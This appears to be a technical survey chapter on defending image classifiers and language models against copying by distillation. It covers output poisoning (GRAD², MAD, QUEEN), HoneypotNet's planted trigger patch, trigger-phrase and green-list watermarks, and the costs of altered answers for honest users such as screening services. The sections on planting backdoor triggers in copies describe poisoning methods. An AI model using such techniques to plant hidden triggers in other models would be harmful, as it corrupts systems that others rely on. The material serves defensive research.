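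Mazeika and colleagues tried this with knowledge-limited copiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They planted one pair at a time, taking the secret image from the served model's test set, and repeated each experiment with three randomly chosen pairs. After training, they compared the probability that the copy gave to the secret label on the secret image with the probabilities it gave to the same label on random test images and to random labels on random images. The probability for the secret pair was well above the other two.

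This shows that small changes to answers about other photographs can, in principle, teach a copy a chosen response, but it is not a usable defence. The researchers assumed that the company could see all the copy's parameters, and they recomputed z after every training step, so the altered answers kept changing while the copier trained. A real company sends each answer once, usually before training begins. The researchers also write that strong surrogates make this kind of reprogramming possible without access to the copy, but their experiment did not test that. To accuse someone of copying, a company would also need to know how often an innocent model gives the same response, which it can't learn from a single image.

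### Planting a response through answers alone

Later work removed the need to see the copy. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, plant a trigger, a small coloured patch that makes the copy give a chosen label to any photograph carrying it. The copier's own photographs never contain the patch. The company replaces only the last layer of the served model, which Wang and colleagues call the honeypot layer, and trains it before opening the service to customers. It repeats three steps, 30 times in their experiments:

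1. Train a small network on the honeypot layer's answers to ordinary photographs, imitating what a copier would do.
2. Adjust the patch so that this imitation copy gives the chosen label when the patch is present.
3. Adjust the honeypot layer to give the chosen label on patched photographs while keeping its answers to ordinary photographs close to the original model's.

For most image classifiers, someone can find a single pattern that causes the same mistake on many different images. The method exploits this existing weakness. The repeated steps shape the served model's ordinary answers so that a network trained on them tends to acquire the weakness that the company has prepared for. Like gradient redirection, the method relies on a simulated copy, but it does all the work in advance, so it solves no optimisation problem for each query. It also sets no limit on how far an individual answer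 may change.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks against five ways of copying, each with 30,000 ImageNet queries. The simulation used 5,000 photographs from an unrelated collection, because the company wouldn't know which images the copier would send. The table below shows the results against Knockoff Nets. Its last column gives the share of patched photographs from other categories that the copy gave the chosen label.

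| Task | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, honeypot | Patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.6% |
| CUB200 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.0% |

Across all five ways of copying, the patch worked on 52.3 to 92.6% of such photographs, compared with at most 2% on copies of undefended models. Even when the copier received only the top label, the patch worked on 76.3 to 92.6%. The copier still got a useful model, since the copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a few points at most. Wang and colleagues suggest that the owner could use the patch to make the copy fail on demand, and that this threat would deter copiers.

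On CIFAR-10, patches larger than 6 by 6 pixels also began to fool the original model, which had no honeypot layer. A large patch could therefore lead to a model being wrongly identified as a copy. The experiments compare marked copies with unmarked ones, so they do not show how often the patch would fool models that other companies had trained from scratch on the same task.

### Marks that fade in the copy

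HoneypotNet's success is not typical of ownership marks. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, tested whether marks in a served model reappear in its copies. They worked with graph neural networks, which classify items in a network by using the links between them. One of their test graphs, Computers, links computer products that customers often buy together. They marked a served model in four ways, copied it with each of twelve attacks, and checked for the mark in both the original and the copies:

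| Mark | Found in served model | Found in copies | Median agreement of copies with served model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| RandomWM | 100% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10.0% | 74.6% |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0% | 84.3% |

Each mark's percentage is the share of the owner's secret tests that the model passes. All four marks look perfect in the company's own model, but three nearly disappear in the copies, even though the copies agree with the served model on most ordinary inputs. Zhao and colleagues point out that two models can agree on ordinary queries and still respond differently to the owner's secret inputs, which probably explains much of the loss. A copier who never sends a secret input can pick up the mark only if the mark also affects the answers to ordinary queries. HoneypotNet and gradient redirection alter those answers on purpose.

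The results also depend heavily on the data. On another graph, RomanEmpire, the simplest attack left BackdoorWM at about 6%, while ImperceptibleWM passed in all three runs. This reverses their order on Computers. A company therefore can't assume that the most durable mark in one test will also be the most durable on other data.

Zhao and colleagues also tested two of the marks under their inventors' own conditions, in case the benchmark had been unfair to them. SurviveWM passed 88.2% of tests in the served model on its original data set but a median of only 5.9% in copies, less than random guessing would give. BackdoorWM did better when the copy had the same architecture as the served model and learned from its full probabilities, reaching 100% in copies on one graph and 70% on Computers, but 0% on two others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the high survival rate in the SurviveWM paper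 is for the served model, not the copies.

### Fingerprints in language models

A language model's owner can hide a mark in the model's choice of words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the last few words determine a "green list" for each new word, often half of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours words on that list. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on such text inherits a weakened form of this preference, so the owner can use the key to test a suspected copy.

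The pushes from this scheme can cancel each other out, as in the toy example. A word may be green after one phrase and red after another, so the copy has to learn many small preferences, each tied to a particular context, rather than a general preference for the word. Marking more words would strengthen these preferences but also make the text worse.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) apply the logic of gradient redirection to this problem in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*. They want the copy to give green words a higher total probability, so they set z to the gradient of that probability, computed on a surrogate. They then give each possible next word a score, defined like a label's value in Gz.

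Computing the score exactly would take too long with tens of thousands of words, so Xu and colleagues simplify it. They assume that changes to the raw scores of different words affect the parameters equally and independently, which holds exactly if only the surrogate's last layer is trainable. Up to a constant, the score of word t becomes

qₜ × (1 − L) if t is green, and −qₜ × L if t is red

Here qₜ is the probability the surrogate gives word t, and L is the total probability of all green words. Suppose the surrogate gives two green words probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, and two red words 0.30 and 0.10. Then L is 0.60, and the scores are 0.20, 0.04, −0.18 and −0.06. This scheme mainly favours the likelier green word, which the copy will learn more readily and which usually reads more naturally. The older scheme would favour both green words equally.

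To test a suspect model, the owner counts how often it picks green words. If the green list covers half the vocabulary, a model that isn't a copy should pick them about half the time. By Xu and colleagues' formula, such a model has at most an exp(−2n(g − ½)²) chance of picking green words in a share g or more of n different contexts. If the suspect picks them in 52% of 10,000 contexts, this bound is about 1 in 3,000. With only 1,000 contexts, the bound is 0.45, so the same 52% would prove nothing.

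Xu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems, using a copy whose architecture differed from the surrogate's and whose probabilities the owner could not see. They trained 100 copies on marked text and 100 on unmarked text. At a threshold that gave no false positives, their method detected 55% of the copies trained on marked text, compared with 24% for the older scheme. They had set both methods to reduce the served model's accuracy about equally, to 67% and 66%. Steering by the gradient therefore clearly improved detection, though it still missed almost half the copies.

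That damage is considerable, given that Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, measured 88.8% for the same served model without any mark on a similar test. They plant a different kind of mark by having a second language model rewrite a tenth of the served model's written reasoning to include a secret phrase of the form "trigger = target", where both parts are arbitrary. The owner later gives the suspect prompts with the trigger and checks whether it produces the target. This method uses no gradients or surrogates to plant the mark, and the served model's accuracy rose slightly, to 91.0%.

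With five test prompts, Ma and colleagues detected the mark in 100%, 55% and 98% of trials on three copies. With twenty, the rates were 99 to 100%, and false alarms stayed between 0 and 2%. The older green-list scheme went undetected in two of the three copies even with twenty prompts, but it works by counting words, which normally takes much more text. These figures aren't directly comparable with Xu and colleagues', because Ma and colleagues drew a new set of prompts for each trial, while Xu and colleagues trained a new copy.

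A repeated phrase is in principle easy to remove, because a copier who finds it can delete exactly those words. Ma and colleagues assumed that the copier didn't know the phrase. They tried deleting the words around every equals sign and paraphrasing all the text. The mark remained detectable, and both steps made the copy worse at mathematics.

An owner may not need to alter the text. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) looks for specially constructed prompts to which the served model already gives distinctive answers. A copy trained only on ordinary answers matched the served model on 88% of these prompts, compared with 31% for the same network before copying. This result comes from a single copy, so it shows only that distinctive answers can pass to a copy without deliberate marking.

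Other watermarks don't change how likely each word is. The secret key replaces the random numbers the served model uses to pick the words of each answer, so someone without the key can't tell the text from unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that such a mark passes reliably to copies and doesn't significantly change how much they learn. Anthropic has put watermarks in the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

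Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, examined what such a mark does to a copy's parameters. They trained the same starting network once on marked text and once on unmarked text from the same served model. They then took the marked network's total change and subtracted the part that lay along the unmarked network's change, which left a direction specific to the secret key. A small step along this direction erased the mark, while much larger steps along the direction of ordinary learning left it detectable. The small pushes from marked text had thus accumulated in a consistent direction that nobody had chosen in advance.

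Chang and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only the suspect model's text. They compute how training on that text would move the parameters of a small unrelated model. They do the same for text from the served model, generated with the real key and with 999 decoy keys. After removing the directions that ordinary models share, they compare the push from each key's text with the push from the suspect's text. For a suspect that is not a copy, the real key gives the closest match in only one test in a thousand on average.

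They tested 1,200 copies, of 24 different designs, for each of three versions of the mark. The versions differ in how many preceding words the key uses. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detection rates were:

| Preceding words used | Chang and colleagues' test | Older test that counts favoured words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1% |

Detection gets harder as the key uses more words, as expected if the pushes accumulate mainly where contexts recur. The older test is affected most because it depends on finding those exact contexts again. The new test can detect a common direction across many contexts.

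The test has to cover the subject the copier was interested in. With the three-word version and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 83% of copies trained on mathematics when the owner asked about similar mathematics problems, 4% with programming questions and 1% with general conversation. It did no better than chance when marked text made up a tenth or less of the copy's training data, but detected over 90% once the share reached three quarters. A copier who mixes answers from several providers could therefore escape detection. Further training on unmarked text also weakened the evidence in the copy's answers, although someone with access to the copy's parameters could still find the mark.

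## Building a stand-in for the unknown copier

The company can't see the copy's parameters, and in a Knockoff Nets attack the copy usually doesn't exist yet when the company answers. The company therefore computes the value vector on a surrogate model and returns the answer that would push the surrogate furthest along z. The altered answer protects the served model only if it also pushes the copy along z, an effect researchers call transfer.

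One surrogate has to represent the copy at many stages of training. The company alters each answer once, but the copier trains on it again in every epoch (a full pass through the stored answers). Mazeika and colleagues trained their copies for 50 epochs, so each answer affected a copy at 50 stages of its training, from nearly untrained to finished.

### What the surrogate has to get right

The surrogate's parameters don't have to match the copy's. The greedy algorithm uses the value vector only to rank the labels, so two networks that rank them the same way lead to the same altered answer. With a small budget, only the highest-valued label and the few lowest ones matter.

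In the cat photograph example, the honest answer is 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck, the target direction is z = (−1, 0, 1), and ε = 0.2. The toy copy's values for the three classes are −0.80, 0.20 and 1.20. A surrogate with values of −0.10, 0.05 and 0.30 gets the scale wrong but still ranks truck highest and cat lowest. The company therefore moves 0.10 from cat to truck, as it would if it could see the copy.

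Now suppose the surrogate ranks cat highest and truck lowest. The company takes all of truck's 0.05 and another 0.05 from dog, gives both to cat, and returns 0.80 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0 for truck. The copy's update becomes +0.40, −0.20 and −0.20, which has the same direction as the honest update but is a third longer. The company has used its whole budget, and the copy learns "cat" faster as a result.

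### Measuring transfer

To compare surrogates, Mazeika and colleagues measured how far each one's altered answers turn the copy's update towards z. They used cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The transfer measure is the average gain in this similarity over all the copier's queries:

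(1/|Q|) Σₓ [cos(ỹᵀG, z) − cos(yᵀG, z)]

Here Q is the set of queries, |Q| is their number, and G is the gradient table of the real copy for query x. The honest answer is y, and ỹ is the answer that the company altered using the surrogate. The researchers could compute this because they had trained the copies themselves. For the toy copy and a single photograph, the measure works out as follows:

| Answer sent | Copy's update | Cosine similarity with z | Gain |
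|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.30, −0.15, −0.15 | −0.866 | |
| Altered, surrogate ranks correctly | +0.20, −0.15, −0.05 | −0.693 | 0.173 |
| Altered, surrogate ranks wrongly | +0.40, −0.20, −0.20 | −0.866 | 0 |

A positive gain means the alteration transfers. Even the successful alteration leaves the cosine similarity negative, so the copy still moves away from z, but less directly.

The measure ignores the length of the update. The wrongly ranked answer lowers the inner product with z from −0.45 to −0.60, which is worse than making no alteration, yet it scores zero. The researchers also recorded the finished copy's error rate.

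### How long to train the surrogate, and on what

Mazeika and colleagues varied the surrogate's training images and length of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained some surrogates on the copier's queries, paired with the served model's unaltered answers, and others on the served model's own training images. They stopped surrogates after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs of a 50-epoch run, where 0 means a network with random parameters.

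They then trained three copies independently for 50 epochs and saved the parameters after each epoch, so that they could measure a surrogate's transfer at each stage of training and average it over the three copies. The target direction was all-ones throughout. Finally, they used each surrogate in the full defence and measured how many mistakes the finished copies made.

Random surrogates transferred very poorly and gave a relatively weak defence. Surrogates trained on the copier's queries transferred better than those trained on the company's own data and did more damage to the finished copies. This makes sense because the company needs to predict how the copy responds to the query images, and a surrogate trained on those images has learned from the same examples as the copy.

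Surrogates stopped early transferred better to copies early in their training, while surrogates trained for longer transferred better to copies further along. Stopping the surrogate after 10 epochs gave the strongest defence in most cases, and GRAD² uses that setting. Mazeika and colleagues infer that transfer early in the copy's training matters more than later transfer.

The copies' training schedule is one possible explanation. The researchers started with large steps and shrank them along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, as it usually does, the first 10 of the 50 epochs account for about 39% of the total step size and the last 10 for about 1%. A surrogate that predicts the copy well only at the end of training is accurate when the copy is barely changing.

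The inference is still tentative. Surrogates stopped after 20, 30 and 40 epochs gave defences of similar strength, but if the defence simply transferred better early in training, that strength should have declined steadily. Surrogates at different stages may also differ in ways unrelated to timing. A more direct experiment would train one copy on altered answers for the first 10 epochs and unaltered answers afterwards, and another copy in the reverse order.

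### Why earlier work preferred random surrogates

These results contradict the advice that came with MAD, which turns the copier's update away from the direction it would take if the model's outputs were unaltered. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) compared a random surrogate with three trained to about 25, 50 and 75% accuracy. In tests on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, the random surrogate gave the best defence. They conjectured that a surrogate with a high loss provides better gradients.

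Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the trained surrogates did badly because they had learned from the served model's data instead of the copier's queries. But their own experiments used the all-ones target, so they don't show whether better training images would have made MAD effective.

MAD's goal may also have favoured random surrogates. If a surrogate already gives exactly the served model's probabilities for a photograph, its honest update is zero and has no direction to turn away from. If the probabilities are only close, the honest update is short, and small differences can change its direction completely. A random surrogate almost always disagrees with the served model, so MAD has a clear direction to work against. The all-ones target doesn't depend on the honest update, so GRAD² can use a well-trained surrogate without this difficulty.

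Orekondy and colleagues also found that alterations designed on a random surrogate affect an unseen copy. With the largest possible budget, ε = 2, MAD turned the copy's update on CIFAR-10 by an average of 114.7 degrees with access to the copy's parameters and 76.5 degrees without it. With ε = 1, the average turn for unseen copies was between 34 and 38 degrees on all three tasks.

This is compatible with the poor transfer that Mazeika and colleagues measured. Almost any change to an answer turns the update somewhat, and MAD counts turns in any direction, while the transfer measure counts only those towards z. Even so, the random surrogate helped MAD a little. The defence became weaker when Orekondy and colleagues replaced the surrogate's gradient table with one that treated all labels alike, or when they moved probability towards a random label.

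### When the copy has a different design

In the main experiments, the surrogate had the same architecture as the copy, but a real company would have to guess the copy's architecture. Mazeika and colleagues therefore took the answers they had altered using a 40-layer Wide ResNet and trained copies on them with a different architecture, VGG-16. VGG-16 is an older network that lacks the Wide ResNet's shortcut connections, which let signals skip layers. As the alterations grew, the copy's error rose almost as steeply as when the architectures matched.

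Orekondy and colleagues had found the same for MAD, using a VGG-16 surrogate against ResNet-34 and DenseNet copies on CIFAR-10. So the company doesn't seem to need the copier's exact architecture. But these networks are all convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters, so the tests don't cover a copier who uses a very different kind of network.

A sensible first guess is that the copier uses the same architecture as the served model. Zhao and colleagues found in tests on graph networks that copying works less well when the two architectures differ, so a copier who knows the served model's architecture has a reason to use it.

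The copier's initial parameters may matter as well. The CIFAR copies started from different random parameters, but many real copiers start from a public pretrained network. The company can download the same network and start its surrogate from the same parameters, which should make transfer easier. The bird experiments used pretrained networks, but surrogates were compared only on the CIFAR tasks.

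### Having all the queries in advance

GRAD² trains its surrogate on the copier's queries, so the company needs those queries before it can compute the altered answers. Mazeika and colleagues assume for simplicity that the copier sends them all in one batch before training begins. They acknowledge that a live service would need continual learning, in which a model keeps training as new data arrive.

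Their experiments follow the batch assumption closely. They trained the served model, altered the answers to a complete set of queries, and then trained the copies on those answers. The accompanying code, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth's *model-stealing-defenses* (2022), comes with about 60 gigabytes of stored answers and trained models. In the largest experiment, with about 184,000 queries, training the surrogate for 10 epochs meant processing more than 1.8 million images before the company could send its first altered answer.

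Customers of a live service expect answers within seconds, so the company can't wait to collect a customer's queries before training a surrogate. The surrogate it uses for the first answers must be trained on other data. The company's own training data are the obvious choice, but surrogates trained on such data gave a weaker defence in the comparison. The published results for GRAD² therefore probably overstate how well it would protect the first answers a copier collects. The surrogate could improve as more queries arrive, but the copier could keep training on the earlier answers.

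The batch assumption also implies that the company knows which queries belong to the copier. In the experiments, each surrogate learned only from one copier's queries, but a real service receives them mixed with those of honest customers. If a copier sends one query in a hundred, a surrogate trained on all the traffic mostly learns what honest customers send. This should matter less for a distribution-aware copier, whose pictures resemble those customers' pictures, than for a knowledge-limited one.

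If the company could identify the copier's queries, it could close the account, but altering the answers might be better because a banned copier knows to try again. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

A copier may spread its queries over thousands of accounts, which makes it hard to decide how many surrogates to train. A separate surrogate for each account would see only a small part of the copier's queries. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar objection to defences that track how much each user has learned. A single surrogate for all accounts avoids this problem, because the model then answers a photograph the same way whichever account sends it, but that surrogate has to learn from the copier's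 queries mixed with other users'.

The company can sometimes find the copier's queries in time, and could then train a surrogate on the suspicious ones. Anthropic says it recognises copiers by large numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and that it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The company would have to update the surrogate quickly, however. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The image experiments give only indirect guidance here, because MiniMax was querying language models.

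### What continual training would demand

Continual training on traffic would also take the surrogate past 10 epochs, the point at which the best surrogates in the experiments had stopped. The company might have to restart it regularly or keep several surrogates at different stages of training. It would also have to prevent forgetting, since a network that trains only on recent data tends to get worse at what it learned before.

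Changes to the surrogate can also change its ranking of the labels, so the same photograph may receive different answers on different days. A copier who noticed could average the answers, much as Tang and colleagues say a copier can do against a defence that alters answers at random. The company could prevent this by storing its first answer to each photograph and repeating it, but it would then keep using the earliest alterations, which are probably the weakest.

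A copier who knows about the surrogate could also interfere with its training, for example by sending many irrelevant photographs and discarding the answers. The company can limit this by ignoring unusual queries, but a knowledge-limited copier's real queries may look just as unusual.

No published work seems to have tested gradient redirection with a continually trained stand-in. Later defences mostly avoid the problem by preparing their stand-ins in advance. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides the served model's training data into separate parts and trains a network on each, using various architectures. For each answer it alters, it averages the probabilities from a random selection of these networks to estimate the copy's output.

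Chen and colleagues aim to reverse the copy's update, which requires estimating only the copy's probabilities. If the copy gives p and the honest answer is y, returning 2p − y reverses the update exactly. For the toy copy's probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, the company would return 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35, changing the update from +0.30, −0.15 and −0.15 to −0.30, +0.15 and +0.15. When the formula gives negative probabilities, they use the valid answer whose update is closest in direction to the reversed update.

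This approach also depends on the stand-in networks being at the same stage of training as the copy. Suppose they have learned more than the copy and give the photograph 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The company then returns 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, and the copy's update is +0.10, −0.05 and −0.05. The copy still moves in the honest direction, but only a third as far. QUEEN begins these reversals once a user's queries have covered enough of a category, so a copier could also delay them by splitting the queries among accounts.

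Other work suggests that a company can prepare for a copier without knowing its exact queries. HoneypotNet's trigger passed to the copies even though its simulated copier had used different photographs. *BODAME* (2021) optimises a replacement for the served model against a simulated copier, and the replacement still protected against copies trained on new queries. Both methods change the served model before the service opens, so they don't show how well a surrogate for gradient redirection would work on unfamiliar queries. ModelGuard uses no surrogate and computes its altered answers from the served model's own probabilities.

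## Measuring what honest users lose

GRAD² alters every customer's answers, so Mazeika and colleagues measure the harm to honest users in two ways. The first measure is the rise in the served model's classification error, the share of test photographs for which its most likely label is wrong. If altering the answers raises the error from 6% to 7%, the rise is one percentage point. The second measure is the ℓ1 distance between the altered and unaltered posteriors, averaged over many answers, which matters to customers who use the probabilities themselves.

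### Why one measure is not enough

A company can make its probabilities almost useless without adding any classification errors. It only has to raise the temperature, a number by which it divides the model's raw scores before applying softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. At a temperature of 15, the cat photograph's answer of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 becomes 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, an ℓ1 distance of 0.68. Cat is still the most likely label, but the customer can no longer see that the model originally gave truck a probability of only 0.05.

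Flattening also harms the copy. The toy copy, which gives the three labels 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, would receive an update of −0.04, −0.06 and +0.10, which lowers its cat score. If we measured only classification error, flattening would appear to defend the model without any loss to honest users.

*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) describes a defence that keeps the served model's accuracy almost intact while lowering the copy's accuracy by at least 20% or forcing the copier to send up to 64 times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, however, it adds 1.26 nats of noise to each answer. A nat is a unit of information, and complete uncertainty among ten labels is 2.3 nats. To avoid overstating how well such defences work, Mazeika and colleagues exclude any result at a given classification error if its average ℓ1 distance exceeds 1.0.

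The ℓ1 distance doesn't capture everything users lose either. Moving 0.05 from cat to dog always gives a distance of 0.10, but it leaves the label unchanged if the honest answer was 0.70 for cat and 0.25 for dog, and changes it if the honest answer was 0.48 and 0.46. The distance also treats large and small probabilities alike. Lowering the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0 counts the same as lowering that of a common one from 0.90 to 0.89, although the first change rules the disease out.

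An average also doesn't show how the error is spread across answers. An average distance of 0.1 could mean that every answer is slightly off, or that 5% of answers are completely wrong and the rest are untouched. GRAD² rules out the second case when ε is small, because it applies the limit to each answer separately.

The two measures of what honest users lose are also computed on different photographs. Mazeika and colleagues measure classification error on the served model's test set, which resembles what honest customers send, but they average the ℓ1 distance over the copier's queries. In the knowledge-limited attack on the bird model, those queries are pictures of general objects. The difference matters little for GRAD², which keeps the ℓ1 distance within ε for every picture, but it could be misleading for a defence that treats unfamiliar pictures differently from familiar ones.

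Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, give a general definition of utility loss that covers measures of this kind. It is the average difference between the honest and altered answers, and the defender chooses how to measure that difference according to what honest users care about. The defender could use the ℓ1 distance, for example, or count 1 when the top label changes and 0 when it doesn't. They recommend comparing defences only at the same utility loss, since almost any defence can do more damage if it can distort the answers more.

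### When an alteration changes the label

A customer who reads only the top label loses nothing until that label changes. Call the honest top label a and any rival b. With a budget of ε, the company can take at most ε/2 from a and add at most ε/2 to b. The gap between them after alteration is therefore at least

(yₐ − ε/2) − (y_b + ε/2) = (yₐ − y_b) − ε

If the gap between the top two probabilities in the honest answer is larger than ε, no other label can overtake the top one. With ε = 0.2, an answer of 0.60 for cat and 0.35 for dog is safe because the gap is 0.25. A simpler test uses only the top probability. If it is above (1 + ε)/2, the other labels share too little probability for any of them to be within ε of it. The top label is therefore safe whenever its probability is above 0.60 for ε = 0.2, or above 0.75 for ε = 0.5.

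When the gap is smaller than ε, the top label may change, but it doesn't have to. In the earlier four-label example, the runner-up, dog, was 0.50 behind cat, so the guarantee ended at ε = 0.50. The label didn't change until ε passed 0.86, because the algorithm was adding probability to truck, which started much further behind. It also took all the probability from ship and dog before taking any from cat.

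The new top label may also be one whose probability the company never changed. Suppose the honest answer is 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog, 0.10 for truck and 0.05 for ship, and the company moves 0.10 from cat to truck. The customer receives 0.35, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, so dog is now the top label.

A changed label isn't always a new error, since the honest label may have been wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Caliber* for a defence that adds random noise to the model's raw scores. As the noise grows, accuracy can fall more slowly than agreement with the honest labels, because some changes correct mistakes. They calculate a lower limit on accuracy by assuming that the noise corrects nothing, and an upper limit by allowing for corrections. When the noise leaves 85% of the original accuracy, the two limits are 2 to 3 points apart on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 8 points apart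 on CIFAR-100, where the models make more mistakes to correct.

The rise in classification error is a net figure. If, out of 10,000 labels, an alteration makes 150 correct ones wrong and 50 wrong ones correct, the error rises by one percentage point, but at least 200 of the labels customers receive are different.

### Who needs the probabilities

Many customers use the probabilities to decide what to do next. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells an image-recognition service, Rekognition, that returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each label. *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* defines the score as the probability that the prediction is correct. By default, the service leaves out labels that score below 50, and customers can have it send low-scoring predictions to human reviewers. For comparing faces, AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends a threshold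 of 99% where accurate matches matter and suggests that 80% may be enough for a personal photo collection.

Alterations far too small to change a label can still affect these customers. Suppose a service returns probabilities of 0.995 for "match" and 0.005 for "no match". The gap is 0.99, so no reasonable budget could change the label. But a budget of ε = 0.02 is enough to lower the first probability to 0.985, and a customer with a 99% threshold would then reject the match.

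Hospitals use thresholds to decide how closely to look at a scan. Transpara, software for breast-cancer screening, gives each set of X-rays a risk score from 1 to 10. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, a study of what AI-assisted screening costs and saves, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) report that Linköping University Hospital has two radiologists read the images if the score is 8 or higher, and one if it is lower. About 30% of examinations get a second reader.

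A small change in such a score can cause a cancer to be missed. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women in Germany whose images were examined independently by two radiologists and the AI program Transpara. A score of 10 from the program sent a case to a review meeting even if neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious. Ten of the 115 cancers found were detected only this way. The program gives a case a 10 if any region of the image scores at least 60 out of 100, and in one of those ten cases the region scored 64. If a defence treated that score as a probability of 0.64, a budget of ε = 0.1 would let it return 0.59, which would have been too low to send the case to the meeting. Another seven invasive cancers scored 9, just below the cutoff.

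The cancer-screening case shows that an average distance of 0.1, the smallest in Mazeika and colleagues' tables, can matter to some users. Nobody has proposed using GRAD² on such a program, and a provider could exempt medical customers.

Customers also use probabilities to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a bicycle sent to an animal classifier. According to *VOLTA* (2026), the simplest and most widely used method is to look at the highest probability and treat a low value as a warning. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) uses this method as the starting point for a plant disease classifier, which should flag images that show none of the conditions it was trained to recognize.

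Altering the probabilities makes the warning less reliable. Suppose the model gives a familiar leaf a top probability of 0.85 and an unfamiliar object 0.70. With ε = 0.2, the defense can move each by up to 0.10 in either direction, so the leaf could end up at 0.75 and the object at 0.80. The customer would then flag the wrong picture. Any two pictures can swap order this way if their top probabilities differ by less than ε.

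### What GRAD² achieves at each cost

Mazeika and colleagues report the copy's error on the served model's test set at three levels of each cost. The figures below are percentages, except the ℓ1 distances in the column headings. "Aware" means the distribution-aware copier and "limited" the knowledge-limited one.

| Task and copier | Copy's error, no defence | Served error +1 point | +2 points | +5 points | ℓ1 distance 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
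|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, aware | 9.0 | 16.4 | 21.5 | 23.4 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, limited | 10.2 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-100, aware | 35.5 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100, limited | 44.5 | 55.2 | 59.3 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| CUB200, aware | 40.3 | 54.1 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 55.6 |
| CUB200, limited | 41.3 | 57.9 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 58.3 |

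GRAD² looks worthwhile when measured by classification error. Giving up one point of served accuracy adds between 7.3 and 16.6 points to the copy's error. Giving up five points instead of two adds only another 1.9 to 5.4 points, so a company has little reason to go that far.

A one-percentage-point rise in the error rate affects customers more on some tasks than on others. The CIFAR-10 model starts with a 6.0% error rate, so its customers would see about 17% more mistakes. The CIFAR-100 model starts at 25.0%, so its customers would see only 4% more.

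The results look much weaker when measured by ℓ1 distance. GRAD² raises the copy's error by 0.4 to 1.8 points at a distance of 0.1, and by 1.1 to 4.8 points at 0.2. The smallest of these increases may be due to chance, since Mazeika and colleagues give no margins of error. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a copy trained on answers altered by MAD had an error rate of 8.7% at both distances, slightly lower than the 9.0% for a copy of the undefended model. GRAD² does substantial damage in all six settings only at 0.5, where it raises the copy's error by 6.5 to 17.0 points.

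The damage also grows faster as the distance increases. For the distribution-aware copier on CIFAR-10, each of the first two increases of 0.1 adds about half a point of error, while each 0.1 between 0.2 and 0.5 adds 1.8 points on average. The greedy algorithm's score, by contrast, rises more slowly as the budget grows. The damage probably starts slowly because a slightly altered answer usually still ranks the right label first, so the copy learns to do the same. The push along z has to be fairly strong before it changes many of the copy's decisions.

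### What one point of accuracy really costs

The error columns and the distance columns describe the same defence at different budgets, so they can be matched by the copy's error. For the distribution-aware copier on CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.5 gives a copy error of 15.5%, slightly below the 16.4% at a one-point loss of accuracy, so the one-point loss must correspond to a distance slightly above 0.5. On CIFAR-100 and CUB200, it corresponds to a distance slightly below 0.5. The pattern is the same for the knowledge-limited copiers. If the copy's error rises roughly linearly between the published values, a one-point loss corresponds to an average distance of about 0.45 to 0.55 in all six settings.

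A distance of 0.5 is a large distortion, because it means the company has moved a quarter of the total probability. Suppose the model gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a photograph, and another label has the highest value for the company. With ε = 0.5, the customer sees a probability of at most 0.75 for cat. The label is still right, so this answer doesn't add to the classification error. But a customer who has a person check every photograph below 0.8 would now have this one checked, along with many others that the model had labeled with near certainty.

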